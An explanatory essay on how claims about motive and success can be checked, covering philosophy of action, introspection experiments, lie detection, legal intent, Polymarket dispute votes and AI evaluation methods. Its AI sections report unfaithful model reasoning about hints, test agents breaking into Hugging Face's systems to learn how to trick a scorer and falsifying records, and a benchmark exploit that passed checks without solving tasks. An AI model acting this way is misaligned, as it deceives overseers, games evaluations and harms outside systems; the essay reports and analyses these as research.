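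Respondents had more trouble ranking the causes of the Depression. Only about one in seven rejected the claim that a 1930 tariff had made it worse, but neither of the survey's two "primary" explanations won general support. Ranking causes wasn't always this hard, since most respondents accepted that economic growth was the primary reason for shorter working weeks.

These figures are rough. Only 48% of the sample replied, about 46 economists and 39 historians, and their views are now three decades old. Whaples also used a generous standard, counting a consensus in favour of a proposition if no more than a third disagreed. Anyone who agreed "with provisos" counted as agreeing, whatever the provisos were.

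Vague wording accounts for some of the disagreement. 26% of economists and 46% of historians disagreed that black Americans had made "substantial" economic gains in the fifty years after 1865, and Whaples suggests that the two groups may have had different standards for "substantial". They also gave opposite answers about a claim on competition and racial coercion, which he explains by economists' greater faith in competitive markets. Two-thirds of economists at least partly accepted that claim, but only 22% of historians did, so a survey of economists alone would have missed the disagreement.

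## Checking claims about motive

Historians can agree on all the orders a government gave in July 1914 and still disagree about why it gave them. A *motive*, the reason somebody acted, is usually harder to check than the act itself because people often have several reasons for doing the same thing.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose Clara gives £500 to a hospital. She wants to help the patients and also wants her neighbours to admire her, but perhaps only one of these reasons led her to give. The hospital's accounts can't show which, because they would record the same £500 either way.

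The American philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of action on this distinction in the 1960s. According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, he held that a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. Clara favours helping the sick and believes that giving to the hospital helps them. She also favours being admired and believes that giving will make people admire her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he thought only causation could distinguish the reason a person acts on from the other reasons they have. On this view, Clara's motive is whichever reason caused her to give.

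Davidson recognised that causation alone is not quite enough to make something a person's reason for acting. Brewer retells Davidson's example of an exhausted climber who is holding her partner on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her wish and her belief caused the fall, but she didn't drop him in order to lose the weight. Some philosophers reject the causal view and say that explaining an action means showing how it made sense to the agent, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant.

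If a motive is a cause, we can look for it by taking it away. Someone could offer Clara the chance to give anonymously, and separately offer her a public plaque for a gift to a charity that she knows achieves nothing:

| Gives anonymously? | Gives for the plaque? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the wish to help is enough |
| no | yes | the wish for admiration is enough |
| no | no | she needs both |
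| yes | yes | either is enough |

If either motive alone is enough to make Clara give, the test doesn't show which one moved her when she gave to the hospital. The test also takes place on a different day from that gift, and Clara may guess its purpose. A donor who wants admiration might like to be known as modest.

A biographer can't run this test on someone who has died, but may find that the person once faced similar conditions. Ten earlier anonymous gifts would be good evidence that Clara did not usually need an audience, and would make it more likely, though not certain, that she didn't need one this time.

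### One act under several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. If a man saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, he is intentionally sawing a plank, but he isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though they are the same plank.

"Did he do it on purpose?" is therefore an incomplete question until somebody says what "it" is. Part of the answer may then be fairly easy to check. A label on the plank with Smith's name, or a message from Smith asking the man to leave it alone, would be good evidence that the man knew it was Smith's.

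Knowing that an action will have a result is different from aiming at that result. A man who is sawing knows that it makes a noise, but he probably isn't sawing to make one.

### Three agents who behave alike

The test of Clara's motives assumed that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring motives from behaviour depends heavily on such an assumption.

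They describe an agent in two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score, which represents how much the agent wants to do it. A *planner*, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. If π is the agent's behaviour in every situation, a planner and reward function fit it when

p(R) = π

Suppose Clara can either give her money or keep it, and she always gives. At least three descriptions fit:

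| | Score for giving | Score for keeping | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Clara | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score |
| Self-defeating Clara | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score |
| Clara of fixed habits | 0 | 0 | gives, whatever the scores |

Clara may be rational and give her money away because she wants to. She may instead want to keep it but act against that goal every time, or she may give out of fixed habit, with no goal at all.

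Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. If whatever she does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a rational agent seeking the highest score will behave exactly as she does. Reversing the scores and having the agent seek the lowest one produces the self-defeating version, and having the agent follow a list of her actions produces the habitual one. All three would therefore fit any results from the anonymous gift and the plaque.

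### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

The self-defeating Clara sounds absurd, and an obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has two steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit Clara's behaviour contain enough information to work out that behaviour. They therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
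2. A programmer who has the behaviour can construct any of the three descriptions with a few extra lines. None of them is therefore much more complicated than the behaviour.

The three descriptions are thus about as simple as any explanation can be. In a realistic description, Clara might be generous but vain, and inclined to give too much when tired. That description would probably need a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each tendency is. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last point with examples but do not prove it.

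Every realistic description also has an opposite of nearly the same length, which reverses all the scores and adds an instruction to reverse them back before choosing. Both descriptions produce the same behaviour, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether Clara likes or hates helping people.

The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the realistic description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic operations, such as reversing a score, in a short program. That seems reasonable, because a language designed to favour one description would already contain the answer.

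Yet people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what humans want and how they make mistakes, which people can't have learned from watching behaviour alone. For example, if we assume that people rarely get an easy choice wrong every time, we can rule out the self-defeating Clara. If we also assume that most people want something, the Clara of fixed habits becomes unlikely.

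I find this convincing for someone who runs out of a burning house. It helps less with Clara's actual motive, because generosity and vanity are both common, so assumptions about human psychology allow either. Those assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### Asking people why they did it

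Clara could tell us why she gave. She knows things about her own thoughts that nobody else does, but she might lie or be sincerely mistaken.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested whether people can identify what influenced them. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

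Another study had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never cited the word pairs as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, either with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description thought it had made the passage more moving.

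Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with general theories about what usually influences people. In support, they found that people who had only read about an experiment made much the same guesses as the participants. On this account, self-reports are likely to be accurate when the real influence was noticeable and plausible, so someone who says she went to the shop because she had run out of milk is probably right.

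These experiments provide stronger evidence about groups than about individuals. If the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. A student who said that her mother used Tide could have been one of them, and her explanation could have been correct.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the results don't show that people can never report such influences accurately. The researchers had also deliberately chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

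*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that researchers have confused the process of making a decision with the causes of that process. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt smoothest, without knowing that its position made it seem smoothest. This is a good defence of introspection but only a partial defence of self-reports as evidence of motive, because Clara may be able to list everything she considered and still not know which consideration made her give.

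According to Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge*, people more often fail to know their own minds because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they suppress unwelcome thoughts. Someone who misstates her motive therefore may not be hiding anything from herself.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on what they called *choice blindness*. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

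Participants noticed the switch immediately about 13% of the time. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, they detected no more than 26% of the switches. When they missed the switch, they usually explained the choice as if they had made it. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found no significant differences between these explanations and explanations of real choices in how emotional, detailed or certain they were.

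The main objection is that people who invent a reason for a choice they didn't make may still remember their reasons for the choices they did make. The experiment also used strangers' faces, and nothing depended on the answer. People would presumably notice a switch in a more important choice, such as a career or a husband. But the experiment shows that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence that the speaker remembers why she chose.

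A report made before the act avoids some of these problems. If Clara wrote to a friend the night before her gift that she hoped the hospital would print her name in its newsletter, she could not have invented that reason afterwards.

### Judging whether somebody is lying

Anyone who relies on Clara's account also has to decide whether she believes it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

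Usually half the statements in these experiments are lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reconsiders the results with this even split in mind. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, and the judges were as accurate as before on both lies and true statements, they would call 47 of the lies and 351 of the true statements lies. Only about 12% of their accusations would be correct. Of the 602 statements they believed, 53 would be lies, or about 9%, compared with 10% if they had believed everyone.

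Professionals such as police officers did not do significantly better than other people at detecting lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people look for the wrong signs or liars give off few useful ones. If liars give off few signs, training people to look harder won't help much. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an innocent person on trial may look deceptive.

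These figures apply to strangers judging a short statement with no other evidence. Somebody who can compare Clara's story with her letters and bank records has an easier task. But even a perfect lie detector would not establish her motive, because she could sincerely be wrong about it. The shoppers who denied that position had influenced them may well have been sincere.

### How courts decide intent

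Courts have to reach verdicts about states of mind despite these difficulties. They make the task easier by asking about intention more often than motive. A man who steals bread to feed his children and a man who steals it to sell both intend to take it, and that is normally enough for theft, though the reason may affect the sentence. In some cases, such as discrimination claims, the reason for an act can decide the outcome.

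The law also has to say which results count as intended. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo, but doesn't want the passengers to die. In an English murder trial, the jury may still find that he intended to kill them if their deaths were virtually certain and he knew it. This replaces a question about his aim with one about what he knew, which is often easier to answer.

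Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of a state of mind, so they build a case from what the defendant did and said. Suppose a driver has killed his business partner and says that it was an accident. The prosecution might rely on three kinds of evidence:

- Planning: he had looked up when his partner walked home, and had hidden a change of clothes nearby.
- Conduct: the car accelerated towards the partner, and there were no signs of braking.
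- Statements: he had told a friend that the partner would not live to see the company sold.

Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation. He might have wanted to arrange a meeting, pressed the wrong pedal or been exaggerating. The prosecution argues that all three explanations could be true only through an unlikely series of coincidences. The jury has to judge this using its own assumptions about how people behave, much as Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

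The law limits some of these assumptions. Under an English statute of 1967, a jury does not have to conclude that someone intended a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of the act, and must consider all the evidence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court barred criminal courts from telling jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions, though jurors may draw that conclusion themselves. Jurors may also consider how a witness behaves. Bond and DePaulo quote an American instruction to take account of a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". Given the lie-detection results, relying on demeanor looks like the weakest part of the procedure.

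A standard of proof then determines how sure the court must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting more false acquittals to have fewer false convictions. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. Neither standard measures how often courts are wrong about intent. DNA evidence can later show that a convicted man was not at the scene, but if he was there, it can't show what he was thinking.

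Two English judges are famous for apparently opposite views on whether courts can check claims about motive. In 1477 Chief Justice Brian heard a dispute over a sale of crops, in which the buyer said he had inspected them and been satisfied. Brian answered that a court cannot try the thought of man, because the devil himself does not know it. But he would have accepted the buyer's case if the parties had agreed that the buyer would tell a named person he was satisfied, and the buyer had done so.

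In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors had borrowed money from the public, supposedly to expand the business, when they meant to pay its debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that a man's state of mind, though very difficult to prove, is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the directors were liable for misrepresenting theirs.

The two positions are compatible. Bowen was right that there is a fact about what the directors intended, and Brian was right that a court needs some outward sign of it. Courts now accept many more kinds of sign than they did in Brian's time.

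The lender in the 1885 case also had mixed reasons, like Clara. He had relied on the directors' statement, but he had also wrongly believed that the company's property secured his loan, and he admitted that he would not have lent the money without that belief. The court required only that the false statement had actively influenced him, and did not try to decide which reason mattered most.

### Motives attributed to AI systems

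Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and readers may take that reasoning as a record of why the model gave its answer. Researchers can test whether the record is accurate much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers, by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. He also cites a 2025 study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

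Deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint requires judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of acknowledgement up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers have one advantage over Nisbett and Wilson, who could not have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first time. They can put the same question to the same model with and without the hint. But a model's answers can also vary for other reasons, such as how busy the server is, so a changed answer does not prove conclusively that the hint changed it.

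Investigators have fewer ways to check motive after an unplanned incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

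This conclusion rested largely on the agents' own words. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary that they searched the written reasoning for why the agents joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it. That motive fits the circumstances, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately.

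The agents wrote this reasoning as they worked, so it is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards. But the reasoning and the messages came from the same agents, so they are not independent sources. There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

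The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't give it the same task with a scorer it already understood and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face.

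## Rewriting a judgement as checkable claims

Someone who makes a judgement can sometimes replace it with claims that a stranger could check. Suppose a town makes buses free for people under 25 to reduce car traffic, and a year later a councillor says, "The policy failed." Her colleagues may accept all her figures and still disagree, because the policy also cost money and helped teenagers get to work. She could make her claim easier to check in at least four ways, but each replaces it with a slightly different claim, which creates a specification gap.

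### Fixing a criterion and waiting

A *resolution criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies which observation will settle a question. Before the buses became free, the council could have agreed to count the policy as a failure unless traffic counters on the three main roads recorded at least 5% fewer cars the following March. Forecasters set such criteria because nobody can score a forecast without knowing what would make it come true.

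Anyone can read the counters, and nobody can switch to judging the policy by cost instead of traffic once the figures are in. But the council has to wait a year, and then learns only about three roads in one month. If a bridge closes that March, the count could fall by 5% even if the policy did nothing. A criterion chosen after the year is over is much less useful, because everyone already knows which thresholds would make the policy look bad.

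### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

Even a criterion about something visible can leave room for judgement. In February 2025 a reporter asked Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, why he wasn't wearing a suit. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*, he promised to wear one after the war, using a Ukrainian word that can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit. The betting website Polymarket then took bets on whether he would wear a suit before July.

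Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July* (2025) reproduces the rule for answering its title question. The answer was "Yes" if somebody photographed or filmed Zelensky "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025, but the rule did not define a suit. The images had to be authentic, and the source for the result was "a consensus of credible reporting".

On 24 June Zelensky wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit. Several headlines and a community-run Polymarket account called the outfit a suit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

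Polymarket leaves disputes to a separate service called UMA, which works like this:

1. Somebody proposes a result, which stands unless somebody else challenges it before a deadline.
2. If the challenges continue, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote on the result. The more tokens they hold, the more their votes count.
3. UMA fines the voters who end up in the minority.

The suit question went to a vote three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares, in which "No suit yet" meant that the question should stay open:

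| Dispute | No suit yet | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | – | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market closed on 8 July with the answer "No". Polymarket Guide put the total traded on it at $242 million, and Struct put it at $275 million. These totals count every trade, so they are larger than the amount people stood to lose.

Both sides had the same photographs. One side argued that the jacket was too unusual to count as a suit. The other, DL News reports, argued that voters' own views on tailoring were irrelevant because the rule referred to what the media believed. That seems the better reading of the wording, although several headlines are not necessarily a consensus. The rule still required judgement, but about "consensus" and "credible" instead of "suit". The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy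 suit bet* reports that UMA's voters also had a precedent, having already decided that a similar outfit in May was not a suit.

A 93% majority would be strong evidence if the voters had judged independently. But a voter who expects to be fined for being in the minority has a reason to predict the other votes instead of looking at the jacket. After the first result, voters could easily predict the next two.

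The question about the suit also stood in for a more important one, whether the war would end. Polymarket Guide describes the bet as essentially one on peace, since Zelensky had said he would wear a suit when the war was over. If the vote had gone the other way, "Yes" would have won while the war was still going on.

### Two disputes from 2026

A similar dispute arose in June 2026 over Polymarket bets on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, explains that the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and that temporary agreements did not count.

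The two governments announced a memorandum in time. The US government said the memorandum ended the conflict, but it included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later talks. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes" while the vote was still open. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* says the market closed with that answer and puts the total across all the related bets at nearly $480 million.

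Pequeño reports in *Misteriozni milioner uložio 179.000 dolara na neuspjeh pregovora sa Iranom ove godine* that the truce had largely collapsed by the time it expired. This doesn't prove that the voters misapplied the rule, which concerned what the agreement stated and not what happened next. Nobody can tell by mid-June whether a peace deal signed in mid-June is permanent, so a criterion with an early deadline has to rely on something available by then, such as the wording of a document.

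Voters can also disagree when the event itself is on record. Strategy, a company that owns a large amount of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Polymarket had taken more than $60 million in trades on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes the disagreement over whether the sale only had to take place by the deadline or also had to be confirmed by then. Voters chose "No".

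Disputes like these are rare. In Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Polymarket spokeswoman says that 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. This is good evidence that a fixed criterion usually works for Polymarket's questions, but the company tries to choose ones with clear answers. The percentage would probably be higher for claims like "the policy failed".

When a dispute does go to a vote, people have to trust the voters, which a clean check would not require. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis carried by Mint found that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. One voter who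 bets on the disputes he helps to settle argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on the research. He may be right, but a bettor has an incentive to vote for the answer that wins his bet, which may not be the correct one.

The council could avoid some of these problems by specifying in advance which counters will be read, on which dates and by whom, and what happens if one breaks. These details make the criterion easier to apply, but they don't make a 5% fall in traffic a better definition of success.

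### Splitting the text into small claims

If the council never agreed on a criterion, it can still check the councillor's report sentence by sentence. Suppose the report contains 20 factual claims and a checker judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, then

chance that all 20 verdicts are right = 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The checker makes exactly one mistake 38% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 claims right, it would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each.

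The chance that all 20 verdicts are right depends heavily on whether the checker's errors are independent. If the errors always came together, for example because all 20 claims relied on one faulty spreadsheet, the whole set would be right 95% of the time. If the checker instead made exactly one mistake in every report, the whole set would never be right, even though each verdict would still be right 95% of the time.

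Splitting is useful even so, because a reader learns which claims failed and can look at them again. It also answers the objection to giving a single rating to a politician's statement when half of it is true. The difficulty is in putting the parts back together. Suppose the report says:

- The town spent £2 million on free buses.
- Car trips rose from 100,000 to 103,000 a day.
- The aim was to reduce traffic.

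All three are true, so a checker who examines only the sentences in the report will pass them all. Together they suggest that the policy failed, but if the town's population grew by 10% in the same year, car trips per resident fell by about 6%.

The checker could add the claim "The report leaves out nothing important." That claim has no short certificate, because establishing it means searching everything the councillor might have mentioned. The word "important" also brings back the judgement that the splitting was supposed to remove. The step from the figures to the word "failed" raises a similar problem, and it may not appear on the list of factual claims. If 14 of the 20 claims are true, that proportion doesn't measure how far the policy failed.

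### Scoring against a written guide

A written scoring guide deals with the last step by stating how the parts combine. The council might give the policy marks out of 10 for traffic, cost and access to jobs, and call it a failure if the average is below 5. As with the head teacher's experience and interview, people still have to choose how much each mark counts and award the marks.

Writing a good guide for every task is slow, so researchers have tried having AI systems write them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a task and, before seeing any attempt or correct solution, writes a program to judge other systems' attempts.

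Veritas starts from a list of the evidence that the program will have. If that evidence can't show whether an attempt met a requirement, Veritas marks the requirement as unchecked instead of inventing a test for it. A person writing a scoring guide could sensibly do the same, for example by leaving a line blank if the council has no measure of whether free buses made teenagers feel more independent. Veritas also gives more weight to what changed than to what anybody wrote about it. An AI agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, and only the airline's database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

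Professional work has requirements beyond those stated in the task. For example, company policy may require an agent handling a refund to get the customer's confirmation first and send a report afterwards. Veritas can look up such rules in a library of 19,603 entries, including 10,007 on finance and 8,821 on law.

Zhang and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official checker, after removing tasks on which the official checker looked unreliable. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

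| Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven simpler systems |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The last two rows better indicate how Veritas would do on new work, because the researchers designed it using tasks from the first two benchmarks. When the automatically written programs were wrong, they mainly rejected correct solutions. Someone writing a scoring guide can make the same mistake by describing one good answer and failing other good ones.

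These figures measure agreement with other programs, not with lawyers, accountants or doctors. Most of the library concerns law and finance, but none of the benchmarks tests legal or financial work, so the results are weak evidence of how well Veritas would judge a contract. The closest comparison with people is a test on 75 pairs of written answers, in which Veritas picked the answer people preferred 92% of the time and one of the simpler systems did so 93% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than deciding whether a single answer is good enough.

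### Asking critics for one flaw

The council could instead publish the councillor's report and invite critics to find a mistake that anyone can confirm without reading the rest. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a test of AI systems on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They worry that people will soon be unable to write hard enough questions or work out the answers, so their method has no answer key. One model writes a question, another answers it, and critics look for a *witness*, an object that proves an error and that a checker can verify from a short excerpt. In a 50-page proof, a witness might be a counterexample to one lemma.

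A critic can also complain that the question is ambiguous or that the answer omits an essential step. Other models judge the complaint, and if they are not unanimous, people decide. A question counts only if its author's answer survives criticism from every other model.

An answer is wrong if a checker confirms a witness against it. When nobody produces a witness, the answer may still contain an error that these critics didn't find in the time they had. If half of all reports contain a serious error and critics expose 70% of those, about 23% of the remaining reports are still wrong, even if the critics never reject a sound one.

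Only some false claims can be disproved briefly. "Traffic rose on all three roads" is false if one counter shows a fall, and "Costs rose by a fifth, from £2 million to £2.6 million" is false because the increase is 30%.

By contrast, one document can't refute "Somebody on the council wanted the policy to fail", because the evidence might be elsewhere. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit subjective evaluation or some claims that something exists, and they tested it only on mathematics. A critic who thinks the councillor cares too little about teenagers' jobs can't point to a line where she made an error, because they disagree about how much those jobs should matter.

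Misleading omissions can be partly checked. If a critic points out that the population grew by 10%, anyone can confirm both the growth and its absence from the report. This can catch a problem that sentence-by-sentence checking misses, but readers still have to decide whether the omission changes the conclusion. A conclusion may also be true despite a confirmed flaw in the argument for it. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem contained a mistake, but the theorem is true.

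### Rewarding the score

All four methods become less reliable when somebody is rewarded for passing the check. If the town pays its transport manager a bonus for a 5% fall at the three counters, he can send drivers down a fourth road that has no counter. The counts would be accurate, but the town would have just as many cars. Before the bonus, a lower count was decent evidence of less traffic, partly because nobody had a reason to lower the count without reducing traffic.

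As an extreme example, Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three software benchmarks AI companies use to compare their models (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench) without solving a single task. The official checkers ran their tests in a part of the computer that the submission could modify, then accepted the output. The exploit shows that cheating was possible, but doesn't show that any company's published score came from it. Still, a training process that rewards high scores would also reward the exploit, even if nobody intended it.

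A rise in the score is harder to interpret when nobody tampers with the check. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) improved a model's results on difficult health questions by up to 26.5%. They did this by steering the model's early words towards what it would write if it had seen guidance such as the experts' scoring criteria. If the criteria list what a patient needs to know, the answers probably did improve. But the model could also score points just by mentioning each item on the list, and scoring with the same criteria can't show how much of the gain came from that.

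A separate check that nobody is rewarded for passing can help tell the two apart. The town could count cars for a week on roads that the manager doesn't know about. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they used an automated process to improve Veritas. They tested each change on one set of tasks and kept it only if agreement with the official verdicts also rose on a second set. They also rejected changes that mentioned a particular task or benchmark. Over 32 rounds, they kept four changes.
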